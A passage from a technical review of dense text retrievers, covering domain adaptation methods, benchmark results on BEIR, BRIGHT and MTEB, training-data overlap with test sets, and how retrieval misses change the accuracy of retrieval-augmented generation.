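| Method | Average of six | FiQA | SciFact | BioASQ |
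|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever trained on MS MARCO | 45.2 | 26.7 | 57.1 | 52.9 |
| + generated questions, contrastive loss | 48.8 | 28.7 | 63.8 | 56.5 |
| + the same, with hard negatives | 46.3 | 26.0 | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| + GPL | 51.5 | 32.8 | 66.4 | 61.0 |
| BM25 | 48.5 | 23.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 |

GPL took a dense retriever from 3.3 points behind BM25 to 3.0 points ahead, without using labelled examples from the target collections. It still trailed BM25 by almost ten points on BioASQ. Hard negatives made the plain contrastive method worse, probably because many of these supposed negatives were good answers.

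The reranker's scores matter more to GPL than the quality of the generated questions. When Wang and colleagues made the generator so random that its questions were almost unrelated to the passages, GPL still gained about three points on FiQA. GPL does need a reasonable amount of text. On Robust04, which has 528,000 documents, training on 10,000 of them raised the score from 39.0 to 41.4, but training on 1,000 lowered it to 37.6.

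Experiments with a pretraining method called TSDAE give some of the best evidence that unfamiliar text itself causes part of the failure. TSDAE deletes 60% of the words in a passage and trains the encoder to produce a vector from which a second network can restore the original. Using it on the target collection before MS MARCO training raised the average from 45.2 to 49.2. Using it on MS MARCO's own passages instead gave 44.4, so the gain came from training on the target texts. Combining TSDAE with GPL gave 52.9.

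GPL adapts a retriever to a new subject more easily than to a new task, because its query generator and reranker were both trained on MS MARCO. *Promptagator* (2022) addressed this by putting a few examples of the task into a large language model's prompt. According to *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025), the model needs only about two to eight query-document pairs to infer what counts as relevant and write thousands more. For ArguAna, the examples would be arguments paired with counterarguments, and the model would write an argument that a given text opposes. The original experiments used a proprietary model with 137 billion parameters, so they did not show whether smaller public models would work.

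### The current recipe

LLM-based retrievers combine these methods on a larger scale and train on large sets of machine-written examples. A task instruction such as "find arguments against this claim" changes the query's vector but not the stored text vectors. In training, each task's queries have their own instruction, so the model can learn several kinds of relevance and use the instruction to tell them apart. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding (2025), which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, is typical. It starts from Qwen3 language models, and a Qwen3 model generated much of its training data.

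However, larger retrievers need more computation. In *DRAMA*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured that one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs about 40 times as much to encode texts as one built on BERT. They therefore used large models to produce training data for small ones. For English, they took 25 million web passages and created examples in three ways.

- A random sentence from a passage serves as the query. An 8-billion-parameter retriever searches the collection, and its top ten results become positives. Results near rank 50 become hard negatives.
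- Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, writes a question about the passage to replace the random sentence. The rest is the same.
- Llama 3.3 also reorders the first 20 results for its question. The best becomes the positive and the bottom ten become the hard negatives.

The positive passage doesn't have to be the one the question came from, which avoids a weakness of earlier synthetic data. Ma and colleagues also had Llama invent the question and both the positive and negative passages, but these examples did not substantially improve the small retrievers.

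To make DRAMA's small encoders, Ma and colleagues cut a one-billion-parameter Llama model down to 0.3 and 0.1 billion parameters, the smaller being about BERT's size, and let each token attend to the text on both sides of it. They report strong results on BEIR and in many languages. But training also included about 2 million labelled examples from web search, Wikipedia question answering and fact checking. BEIR contains datasets of the same kinds, so DRAMA's results on BEIR's finance and science datasets are a better test of how it handles unfamiliar data than its overall average. Ma and colleagues point out that many other recent retrievers were also trained on data from the evaluation tasks.

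### Better questions or more varied ones?

In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training questions written by a language model, those that resemble human questions and those that differ from each other. They had GPT-4o-mini write the questions and used 80,000 MS MARCO documents in the main experiments. For a text on a management method called RBA, the varied set included "If a community adopts RBA, what changes can be expected?" and the bare keywords "Community impact".

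The table shows nDCG@10 (×100) for Contriever after training on each kind of question. The in-domain test uses the two TREC Deep Learning sets. Multi-hop questions need facts from more than one text.

| Training questions | In-domain | BEIR (14 datasets) | BRIGHT (12) | Multi-hop (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, one per document | 57.5 | 40.4 | 7.1 | 50.4 |
| Modelled on examples, one per document | 56.3 | 41.3 | 7.8 | 52.7 |
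| Varied, one per document | 52.9 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 52.8 |
| Varied, three per document | 53.3 | 40.8 | 9.1 | 55.2 |

Training on human questions worked best in-domain, while training on varied questions worked best on multi-hop questions and better than human questions on BRIGHT. The choice made little difference on BEIR, where going from one varied question to three slightly lowered the average score. Outside the training domain, then, varied questions help mainly on harder questions.

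To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Feng and colleagues generated five questions for each of 8,000 documents, either varied or close paraphrases. They suspected that the benefit of variety depends on the complexity of the test questions, which they estimated by counting each question's distinct words, excluding common ones such as "the". The last three columns give the change in nDCG@10, in points, when varied questions replace paraphrases.

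| Test set | Content words per question | Contriever | RetroMAE | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelHopQA | 11.6 | +9.9 | +9.7 | +9.9 |
| MuSiQue | 8.6 | +0.5 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 8.6 | +4.0 | +5.7 | +8.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 6.3 | −3.1 | −1.0 | +1.9 |

They call the pattern the Complexity-Diversity Principle and report correlations of at least 0.95 between the number of content words and the benefit of variety in all 14 conditions they tested with Contriever and RetroMAE. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they all rest on the same four datasets. NovelHopQA, which contributes most to the correlations, also differs from the others in using long passages from novels. MuSiQue and HotpotQA have almost the same word count but gained quite different amounts from variety. For Qwen3-Embedding, the four figures in the table give a correlation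 of only about 0.74.

The gain on NovelHopQA itself is large and appears in all three retrievers, but it depends on having several questions per document. With only one question per document, Contriever scored 50.3 on NovelHopQA after training on varied questions and 54.3 after training on paraphrases.

Feng and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training questions with more content words, without generating new data. This raised BEIR scores by 1.0 point for Contriever, 2.8 for RetroMAE and 0.2 for Qwen3-Embedding, but lowered each model's in-domain score by roughly one point.

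### Training that makes a retriever worse

Extra training on narrow data can undo earlier gains, as it did when DPR was trained only on questions about birthplaces. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) found losses even when four fifths of the training data was ordinary.

Ralev and colleagues wanted to make retrievers sensitive to small changes that reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Dense retrievers tend to give such pairs very similar vectors. They trained the baseline models on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions. For the comparison models, they added 23,857 near-misses, which made up 19.2% of the resulting mixture. Each near-miss used the same sentence as the query and the positive, and an altered version as the negative. The alterations added or moved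 a negation, swapped who did what, or reversed a spatial relation. The table gives zero-shot nDCG@10 (×100) on NanoBEIR, a smaller version of BEIR.

| Starting model | Ordinary examples only | With near-misses | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 43.9 | 40.1 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 46.7 | 42.4 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 48.1 | 44.2 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 54.3 | 32.4 | −40.3% |

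In return, the models became better at separating sentences that differed in a negation or a spatial relation. The improvement was less clear for swapped roles.

Ralev and colleagues attribute the losses to representing each text as a single vector. They build on a geometric argument that a vector which must stay close to everything a text mentions ends up near the sum of the vectors for those things, and that sum is the same in any order. Separating "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" then competes with grouping texts by topic.

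The losses are real, but the experiment doesn't establish that a shortage of room in the vector caused them. Pairing a sentence with itself teaches a model nothing about matching questions to answers, and the experiment had no control model trained on the same number of such pairs without the altered sentences. Training took only about four minutes per configuration. A shortage of room would also be an odd explanation for the fourth model's collapse, since its vectors are twice as long as those of the other three. The results do support a practical warning that a modest share of unusual negatives can lower a retriever's scores on other tasks by several points, and a developer who tests only the new skill won't see the drop.

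### BM25 as the teacher

BM25 still did better than the adapted retrievers on collections full of specialised terms, which suggests that its rankings could be used to train those retrievers. *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval* (Wei, Han and Yang, 2025) describes a method for this called BMEmbed. It is meant for private collections, such as a company's internal documents, where an employee may search for a product code that appears nowhere else.

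GPT-4o first extracts events from the collection, and GPT-4o-mini writes queries about them. BM25 ranks the collection for each query. Its top 1,000 results (4,000 for legal texts) fall into six to nine bands, narrow near the top and wider further down, and the method samples one text from each band. The embedding model then trains to reproduce BM25's preferences among these texts. If $r_j$ is BM25's score for text $j$ and $s_j$ is the model's cosine similarity, the loss for one query is

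$$L = -\sum_{j} p^{r}_j \log p^{s}_j, \qquad p^{r}_j = \frac{e^{r_j/\alpha}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\alpha}}, \qquad p^{s}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the top text dominates. For three texts with BM25 scores of 12, 8 and 4, the target shares are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $\alpha = 2$, and 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12 at $\alpha = 5$. Unlike the usual contrastive loss, this loss doesn't treat any text as simply right or wrong.

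Wei and colleagues simulated private data with three public datasets released after the embedding models, so the models had probably not trained on them. The table shows the percentage of queries with relevant evidence in the first four results. "Contrastive" means ordinary training on the passages that GPT-4o marked as evidence for the events.

| Retriever | Multihop-RAG (news) | Finance-RAG | LegalBench-RAG |
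|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 7.6 |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 59.7 | 41.4 | 16.7 |
| + contrastive | 56.0 | 43.6 | 17.9 |
| + BMEmbed | 68.3 | 45.4 | 20.6 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 36.6 | 17.4 |
| + contrastive | 48.3 | 46.8 | 16.7 |
| + BMEmbed | 71.5 | 48.4 | 19.0 |

Before adaptation, both LLM-based retrievers trailed BM25 on the news and finance collections, the larger one by more. Adapting them with BMEmbed took an hour or two of training on several GPUs and raised their scores on all three datasets, by up to 16.5 points. Ordinary contrastive training lowered the score in three of the six combinations of retriever and dataset. On Finance-RAG, the adapted Qwen2 model still scored slightly below BM25 on every reported measure, although Wei and colleagues write that BMEmbed consistently beats BM25.

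To check whether the adapted Qwen2 model had only learned to imitate BM25's term matching, Wei and colleagues replaced the important terms in the Finance-RAG queries with synonyms, for instance "government grants" with "public subsidies". The share of queries with relevant evidence in the top ten fell from 57.4% to 16.1% for BM25, from 57.0% to 26.8% for the adapted model, and from 53.8% to 24.4% for the unadapted model. BMEmbed had therefore improved the matching of exact terms without weakening the model's ability to recognise synonyms, although the number of successful searches fell by more than half for all three systems.

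## Have current embedding models closed the gap?

BM25 beat two LLM-based retrievers on news and finance collections in tests by Wei and colleagues, but on BEIR, neural retrievers now do much better against BM25 than they did in 2021. In April 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for BM25 and eight neural retrievers on 30 datasets. The neural retrievers were two small encoders (Contriever and BGE-M3), three general-purpose LLM-based retrievers (Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Linq-Embed-Mistral and gte-Qwen2-7B, here called Qwen3, Linq and GTE) and three LLM-based retrievers trained for questions that require reasoning (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed). The six LLM-based models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each reads a task instruction before the query. The table gives average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

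| Retriever | Type | MS MARCO (3 test sets) | BEIR (13 datasets) | BRIGHT (12 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 40.2 | 42.0 | 14.5 |
| Contriever | small encoder | 58.3 | 47.3 | 15.0 |
| BGE-M3 | small encoder | 57.8 | 50.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 | general LLM-based | 64.8 | 64.9 | 22.7 |
| Linq | general LLM-based | 64.2 | 62.2 | 24.2 |
| GTE | general LLM-based | 64.4 | 62.8 | 23.3 |
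| ReasonIR | reasoning LLM-based | 53.3 | 52.7 | 24.3 |
| DIVER | reasoning LLM-based | 54.5 | 53.5 | 29.0 |
| ReasonEmbed | reasoning LLM-based | 55.2 | 48.3 | 37.9 |

TAS-B, the strongest early dense retriever on MS MARCO, beat BM25 by 18 points on that dataset but had no lead on BEIR. Qwen3 beats BM25 by 22 points on the same MS MARCO test set and by 23 on BEIR, so the advantage now carries over to other datasets.

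These margins depend on the BM25 baseline, which Li and colleagues ran in Gensim, a Python library. The BM25 scores that Thakur and colleagues published with BEIR average 44.0 on the same 13 datasets, two points higher. Individual scores differ much more. In the Gensim run, BM25 scored 60.3 on FEVER and 52.9 on TREC-COVID, compared with 75.3 and 65.6 in the BEIR paper. Against the published scores, Qwen3's lead on BEIR shrinks but is still 21 points. The choice of baseline matters more for small encoders such as Contriever, whose average lead falls from 5.3 points to 3.3 and whose 15-point lead on FEVER disappears.

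Touché-2020 is the only one of the 13 datasets where BM25 beats Qwen3, by 44.4 to 35.7. The size of this lead also depends on which BM25 score is used, because the published score is 36.7, only one point above Qwen3's. The dataset's texts and labels have faults, so neither margin is strong evidence of how well Qwen3 finds arguments. BioASQ would have been a more informative test because its gene and protein names gave earlier dense retrievers a lot of trouble, but Li and colleagues did not include it.

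Retrievers have improved substantially on ArguAna, an unfamiliar task in which the relevant text argues against the query. Contriever scored 44.5 and BGE-M3 54.0, while the three general LLM-based models scored between 68.2 and 76.6. The instruction given to the LLM-based models supplies information missing from the query, which probably explains part of the improvement. These models are also much larger and trained on more varied data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

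### Separating the model from the dataset

A plain average treats a dataset of 49 queries like one of 10,000, and it mixes easy datasets with hard ones. Li and colleagues therefore also fitted a *linear mixed-effects model* to the scores of individual queries. They sorted the data by task, by type of query and by source of the texts, and fitted one model for each classification:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{retriever}} + \beta_{\text{type}} + \beta_{\text{retriever}\times\text{type}} + u_{\text{dataset}} + v_{\text{query}} + \epsilon$$

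Here $y$ is one retriever's nDCG@10 on one query. The $\beta$ terms estimate how good the retriever is, how hard the type is, and how much better or worse the retriever does on that type than its general level suggests. The terms $u$ and $v$ account for the difficulty of the particular dataset and query, and $\epsilon$ is the residual. The fitted model gives an adjusted mean, which is a retriever's expected score on a dataset of average difficulty.

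The adjusted means over 11 tasks are 49.1 for Qwen3, 48.1 for GTE and 47.9 for Linq, compared with 38.3 for BGE-M3 and 30.4 for BM25. Plain averages rank the groups in the same order. The interaction between retriever and type was highly significant in all three analyses, so how much better one retriever is than another depends on the type.

Some of the adjusted means are misleading, though. On texts from online communities, ReasonEmbed has an adjusted mean of 4.5 and BM25 has 26.6, but ReasonEmbed scores at least 35.5 on all nine datasets in that category and beats BM25 on eight of them. The exception is Quora, which supplies 10,000 of the category's 11,397 queries and where ReasonEmbed trails BM25 by 28 points. Weighting all nine differences by the number of queries gives a deficit of 22 points, the same as in the adjusted means. The statistical model then applies that deficit to a dataset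 of average difficulty, where BM25 would score only 26.6.

The same effect probably explains the "near-complete failure" of ReasonEmbed that Li and colleagues describe on requests for instructions and for personal experience (adjusted means of 0.2 and 0.8), since questions like "How can I do ...?" are common on Quora. Qwen3's adjusted lead of 30 points over BM25 on specialised collections comes mostly from ArguAna, which has two thirds of the queries in that category. The mixed-effects model corrects for a dataset's difficulty, but one large dataset can still dominate a category's result.

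### What specialising in reasoning costs

ReasonEmbed is the best retriever on nine of the 12 BRIGHT datasets but has the lowest BEIR average of the six LLM-based models. Li and colleagues call this trade-off a *specialization tax*. The most extreme case is Quora, where the task is to find paraphrases of a question. ReasonEmbed scores 48.5 there, while the general LLM-based models score 89 to 90 and even BM25 scores 76.9. ReasonEmbed also scores lower than BM25 on HotpotQA (44.4 versus 60.1).

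Even without Quora, ReasonEmbed averages 15 points less than Qwen3 on BEIR. ReasonIR and DIVER trail Qwen3 by 12 and 11 points on the full BEIR average, and all three reasoning models score about ten points lower than Qwen3 on MS MARCO. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) likewise finds that specialised methods often do worse than strong general-purpose embedding models when tested on both kinds of benchmark.

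ReasonEmbed and Qwen3-Embedding both have eight billion parameters and start from Qwen3 language models, so size can't explain ReasonEmbed's losses. The difference must come from how their developers trained and prompted them. It is less clear that reasoning examples caused the losses. A developer who trains on reasoning questions may leave out ordinary search questions and duplicate questions, in which case the model never learned the ability it seems to have lost. DIVER scores 88.4 on Quora, so training for reasoning doesn't have to make a retriever bad at finding duplicate questions. Adding reasoning examples to a general model's training data while keeping everything else the same would settle the matter.

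Typing errors also hurt reasoning models more than general LLM-based models. Li and colleagues added one typing error, such as a missing letter or two swapped letters, to each MS MARCO query. This lowered nDCG@10 by about 27% for the reasoning models DIVER and ReasonEmbed, compared with 6% to 12% for the general LLM-based models. The drop was about 42% for Contriever and 17% for BGE-M3.

Replacing one word in a query with a synonym lowered every neural model's performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%. Some of that loss comes from the test itself, because the automatic replacements can be clumsy. One turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". MS MARCO queries also average only six words, so one bad substitution removes much of the information. On HotpotQA, whose questions average nearly 18 words, paraphrasing the whole question lowered performance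 by only about 3%.

### BRIGHT: when the query and the answer share neither words nor topic

The 1,384 queries in BRIGHT are very different from the training examples in MS MARCO. In *BRIGHT*, Su, Yen and colleagues collected them from StackExchange forums, the programming site LeetCode, mathematics competitions and similar sources. A typical question in the survey's examples is about a tree that sprouts again after being cut. The relevant passage explains how plants regenerate from a tissue called meristem, but it doesn't look relevant until the reader works out that this mechanism answers the question.

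*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes three groups of datasets in BRIGHT. Seven datasets use StackExchange posts. Two cover programming, where the relevant text is documentation or a similar solved problem. Three cover mathematics, where the relevant text states a theorem that the problem needs or solves another problem with the same theorem. For the StackExchange datasets, annotators took passages from pages linked in accepted or highly rated answers. They then used Google to find pages on the same topic that don't help answer the post, and added those to the collection. Retrieving a useful page that no answer linked to can therefore count as a mistake, as in older test sets.

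The form of the queries also changes, with average lengths ranging from 92 words in one theorem dataset to 819 in the robotics dataset, where people tend to paste in logs and code. A low score on BRIGHT can therefore reflect the need for reasoning, the length of the query or an unfamiliar subject.

When Su and colleagues first tested retrievers in 2024, SFR-Embedding-Mistral scored 18.3 and BM25 scored 14.5. SFR-Embedding-Mistral was then the top embedding model on a widely used leaderboard, and newer general-purpose models have not improved much on its score. Qwen3 averages 22.7, which is 8 points above BM25, but about two thirds of that lead comes from two of the mathematics datasets, which draw on a collection called TheoremQA. Its lead averages only four points on the seven StackExchange datasets, and it scores below BM25 on Pony, a dataset about a rare programming language (1.0 against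 7.9).

Rerankers can fail on BRIGHT too. On BEIR, reordering BM25's results with a reranker had raised scores by 11%. On BRIGHT, the small reranker MiniLM lowered BM25's score from 14.5 to 13.1 when reordering the top 10 results, and to 8.3 when reordering the top 100. Reranking with GPT-4 raised the score to about 17 in both cases.

GPT-4 helped far more when Su and colleagues had it reason about the question and then searched with that reasoning instead of the question. BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, ahead of every dense retriever on the leaderboard at the time, while E5-Mistral's rose only from 17.9 to 22.1. Once GPT-4's reasoning includes the word "meristem", word matching can find the passage. Much of BRIGHT's difficulty therefore lies in working out what a good answer would cover, which a system can do before it searches.

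Developers have since tried to build this step into the retriever. According to the survey, they have language models write reasoning-heavy questions and search for hard negatives that share the question's topic but don't help answer it. AURA, the retriever in *Learning When to Think* (2026), generates its own reasoning before it computes the query vector, but only when it predicts that this will help. The table compares average scores on BRIGHT, with the search agent from *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) in the last row.

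| System | What it searches with | nDCG@10 (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | original question | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | original question | 22.7 |
| BM25 | GPT-4's reasoning | 27.0 |
| DIVER (4B) | original question | 28.9 |
| DIVER (4B) | question expanded by GPT-4 | 32.1 |
| AURA | question and its own reasoning | 34.7 |
| ReasonEmbed (8B) | original question | 37.9 |
| Search agent with GPT-5.4-mini | repeated searches of its own | 53.4 |

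The scores come from different papers with different settings, so small differences mean little. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) gives the same warning about its list of published BRIGHT scores. *Learning When to Think* ranks AURA first among the systems it compares, but Li and colleagues measured a higher score for ReasonEmbed, which does no reasoning at search time.

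Complete systems have improved faster than single retrievers. The top score on the official leaderboard was 40.3 in early June 2025, and *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) puts it at about 46 by the end of August. The leading systems typically used a language model to expand the query or rerank the results. *INF-X-Retriever* took the lead in December 2025, according to its developer's model page, infly's *inf-retriever-v1-pro*. The system reduces a long question to its underlying intent, then runs one dense search without a reranker. By July 2026, the best search agent in *A New Role for Relevance* averaged 53.4, just ahead of a rival agent at 52.9.

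A strong reranker does not guarantee a high score. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (November 2026) compared 22 ways of using recent models to reorder results on BRIGHT. The best scored 26.3, and the best dedicated commercial rerankers scored 23.5. All of them scored well below ReasonEmbed alone, though a reranker's score also depends on the retriever that supplies its candidates.

The higher scores also require more computation. The survey estimates that pipelines with reasoning rerankers need on the order of $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations and multi-step agents $10^{16}$. A single-vector retriever runs its network once to encode the question. BRIGHT is therefore still a hard test for embedding models, even though a system with enough computation can get more than half of the possible score.

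### A change of language

The multilingual version of Contriever, trained with English labels, could already find Swahili passages for Swahili questions. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) tested a related shift. They had a language model, Gemma 3, rewrite existing test data in eight ways, including paraphrasing, expanding, summarising and translating it into languages such as Spanish, Turkish and Arabic. In the retrieval tasks they changed only the queries, so a model might have to match a Turkish question with an English passage.

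On 19 English datasets, the 11 embedding models lost an average of 8.4 points over all rewritings, or 4.6 points without the translations. The overall figure is the average of three groups of rewritings, including translation, so translation alone must have lowered scores by about 16 points. For the four explicitly multilingual models, the same calculation gives a loss of about 6 points. Larger models also handled translation better within each of the three model families that Frank and Afli compared, although size made little difference on the other rewritings.

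Multilingual training thus removes most but not all of the loss. Llama-Nemotron-Embed-8B, one of the four multilingual models, still dropped 12.6 points on English data when each text was translated into a randomly chosen language. However, only three of the 19 English datasets are retrieval tasks. The others include classification and sentence similarity, and in some of those tasks the models had to compare texts in two different languages. The loss in an ordinary search could therefore be quite different.

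### Is BEIR still a zero-shot test?

Thakur and colleagues designed BEIR for retrievers trained on MS MARCO and little else. Current models train on many public datasets, often including BEIR's own training examples, as Ma and colleagues pointed out when they introduced DRAMA. The test questions can still be kept out of the training data, but a model trained on 100,000 FEVER claims does not face an unfamiliar task when it is tested on new ones.

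The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which combines retrieval with tasks such as classification and clustering, runs the best-known public leaderboard for embedding models. Its maintainers, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a *zero-shot score* that they added to show how much of the benchmark a model has trained on:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

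Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number whose training examples were used to train the model. A model trained on two of 40 datasets has a zero-shot score of 0.95. E5-Mistral has that score on the English version of MTEB.

Chung and colleagues call the score a coarse estimate. It covers the whole benchmark, so if ten of the 40 datasets are retrieval tasks and the model trained on two of those, the share of unseen retrieval datasets is only 0.8. It also counts each dataset as either seen or unseen. Climate-FEVER counts as unseen for a model trained on FEVER, although both ask for evidence about a claim and search almost the same 5.4 million Wikipedia articles. Machine-written training data causes a similar problem, since a language model can write data that imitates a benchmark's task without using any of its examples.

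The score also depends on developers disclosing their training data. At first, the leaderboard by default showed only models with a score of 100% or unknown training data. This hid models whose developers disclosed using even one benchmark dataset but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. Users objected that the filter punished openness, and the maintainers removed it and displayed the scores instead. They also observe that the highest-ranked models on the older English leaderboard reached their positions by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked models might generalise better.

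HTEB offers some evidence that models have not merely learned the wording of particular datasets. If they had, rewriting the texts should lower their scores more on datasets they had trained on. Frank and Afli found no sign of this. Scores fell by 8.35 points in the 33 combinations of model and English dataset with known training overlap, and by 8.84 points in the 157 without it.

This doesn't rule out every gain from training on a dataset. Such training also teaches a model the dataset's subject and rule for relevance, and both still apply when the questions are reworded, so a model could keep its entire gain. The two groups also contain different models and datasets, and retrieval is only a small part of the analysis, which covers every kind of task. Frank and Afli note that the records show only known overlap.

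BEIR includes training examples for six of the 13 datasets that Li and colleagues used: NFCorpus, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FiQA, FEVER and SciFact. If training on those examples were the main source of Qwen3's advantage, its lead over BM25 should be much larger on those six. With the published BM25 scores, the lead averages 21.2 points on the six and 20.7 on the other seven. This is a rough check, because the seven include Climate-FEVER and Quora, whose question pairs are available elsewhere. Still, a lead of 29 points on TREC-COVID or 17 on SCIDOCS would be hard to explain by training on FEVER or HotpotQA.

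Tests that appeared after a model's release are more convincing. Linq came out in May 2024 and GTE in June, and the first BRIGHT results are from July. Both models beat BM25 on BRIGHT by about nine points, so they had learned something that transfers to questions their developers could not have prepared for. The base language models may have been trained on some of the same forum posts, but not on BRIGHT's relevance labels.

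The three datasets that Wei and colleagues used to imitate private collections were also newer than the models, but on two of them, news and finance, E5-Mistral trailed BM25 by about ten points. E5-Mistral is older than Qwen3, and the queries were full of exact names and terms, which favor BM25. Still, a developer who had looked only at BEIR averages would have expected E5-Mistral to win.

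## What does a retrieval failure cost a retrieval-augmented system?

A user of a RAG system sees the answer and not the ranking, so a retrieval failure matters only if it changes the answer. For a system that searches once and then answers,

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a_{\text{hit}} + (1-r)\,a_{\text{miss}}$$

where $r$ is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence, $a_{\text{hit}}$ is the generator's accuracy on those questions, and $a_{\text{miss}}$ is its accuracy on the rest.

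Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, measured all three for combustion science. They had a language model write questions from segments of papers and reports, and kept 436 of them. The embedding model BGE-M3 then searched 2,982 such segments and passed its top five to the generator. It found the segment that a question came from 43.7% of the time. Accuracy was about 70% on those questions and about 50% on the others, so the formula gives

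$$0.437 \times 70 + 0.563 \times 50 \approx 58.7$$

which is close to the 58.2% that they measured. If the retriever had found every source segment and $a_{\text{hit}}$ had stayed at 70%, accuracy would have risen by only 11 points.

Each extra point of recall raises accuracy by $a_{\text{hit}} - a_{\text{miss}}$, or 0.2 points here. If the retriever lost 20 points of recall on unfamiliar data, this system would lose four points of accuracy. If the generator could answer only 10% of the questions whose evidence was missing, the same loss of recall would lower accuracy by 12 points.

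The 50% accuracy on misses is surprisingly high, since the generators answered only 23.4% of the questions with no retrieved text. A miss in this experiment means the exact source segment was not in the top five, but another segment may have contained the same fact. When Yang and colleagues searched a similar amount of combustion text that did not contain the answers, accuracy was 21.1%. So having no evidence at all probably lowers accuracy by closer to 50 points than 20.

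The generators still made mistakes when retrieval found the right segment. They answered 70% of those questions correctly, compared with 87.3% of all questions when they received only the sentences that supported the answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the 17-point gap to the other retrieved segments, which they say obscured the answer. That is plausible, but the questions on which retrieval succeeded may differ in difficulty from the full set, and the generators also had to find the key sentences within a longer segment.

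The range from 23% to 87% also overstates how much retrieval can help on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues rewrote or dropped questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory, and dropped those it couldn't answer from the supporting sentences.

### Missing evidence, distraction and insufficient text

When the evidence is missing, the generator could fall back on what it learned in training. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested how often it does so. Their dataset, RedQA, has questions about company reports, US law, patents and Wikipedia articles, and each question needs one to four facts. They used BM25 and eight embedding models as retrievers, with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the generator. A search counted as a hit only if the top ten passages contained every fact needed. They also asked GPT-5 Mini the same questions without retrieval.

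On finance questions that GPT-5 Mini could not answer without retrieval, it was right 82% to 83% of the time when retrieval succeeded and 24.9% of the time when retrieval failed. On these questions, each additional point of recall therefore adds more than half a point of accuracy.

Misses also caused GPT-5 Mini to fail on questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. After a miss, it got only about half of these right on the three specialised collections, and 9.6% on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee found that it deferred to the incomplete passages and declined to answer.

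Missing evidence matters most for obscure subjects, because language models know least about them. Mallen and colleagues showed this in 2023 with PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. Dense retrievers are also weak on obscure names, as EntityQuestions had shown, so both $r$ and $a_{\text{miss}}$ tend to be low for these questions. A system's average accuracy can hide this if most of its test questions are about well-known subjects.

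Retrieved passages can also mislead. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes a distracting passage as one that is semantically related to the question but irrelevant to its answer. In its experiments, irrelevant results were more distracting when they came from strong retrievers than from weak ones, and more likely to distract near the top of the ranking than further down. A better retriever could therefore both raise $r$ and lower $a_{\text{miss}}$. In the combustion example, ten extra points of recall would add two points of accuracy, but a fall in $a_{\text{miss}}$ from 50% to just below 46% would cancel the gain. However, the harm from irrelevant text depends on how it relates to the query, and some off-topic documents even help, according to the summary of earlier research in *MUDDLE* (2026).

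An experiment in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) suggests that even good passages can interfere with one another. For 1,000 training questions from each of four datasets, Zhou and Chen ranked the first 100 retrieved passages by how probable each one made the correct answer. The generator, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answered 85.1% of the Natural Questions sample correctly when given only the best passage, and 76.2% when given the best ten. Accuracy on the other three datasets fell by 4.5 to 12 points.

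Part of that drop is a selection effect, because the top passage was chosen for making the generator answer correctly when it was the only text in the prompt. Extra passages can help in an ordinary ranking, where the first passage is often wrong. On the same questions, accuracy with the retriever's own ranking rose from 49.1% with one passage to 51.4% with ten.

Some retrieved text is on topic but doesn't contain enough to answer the question. The generator can then decline, as GPT-5 Mini often did, or answer anyway and be wrong. In a multiple-choice test, it generally has to pick an answer. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on three sets of medical exam questions. Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection searched. The retrieved text evidently turned some right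 answers into wrong ones, although these scores don't separate the effect of insufficient text from that of distraction.

Retrieving a false statement harms accuracy more than retrieving nothing. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text that named the wrong answer, it was much less accurate than when it had no text.

### The same generator with different retrievers

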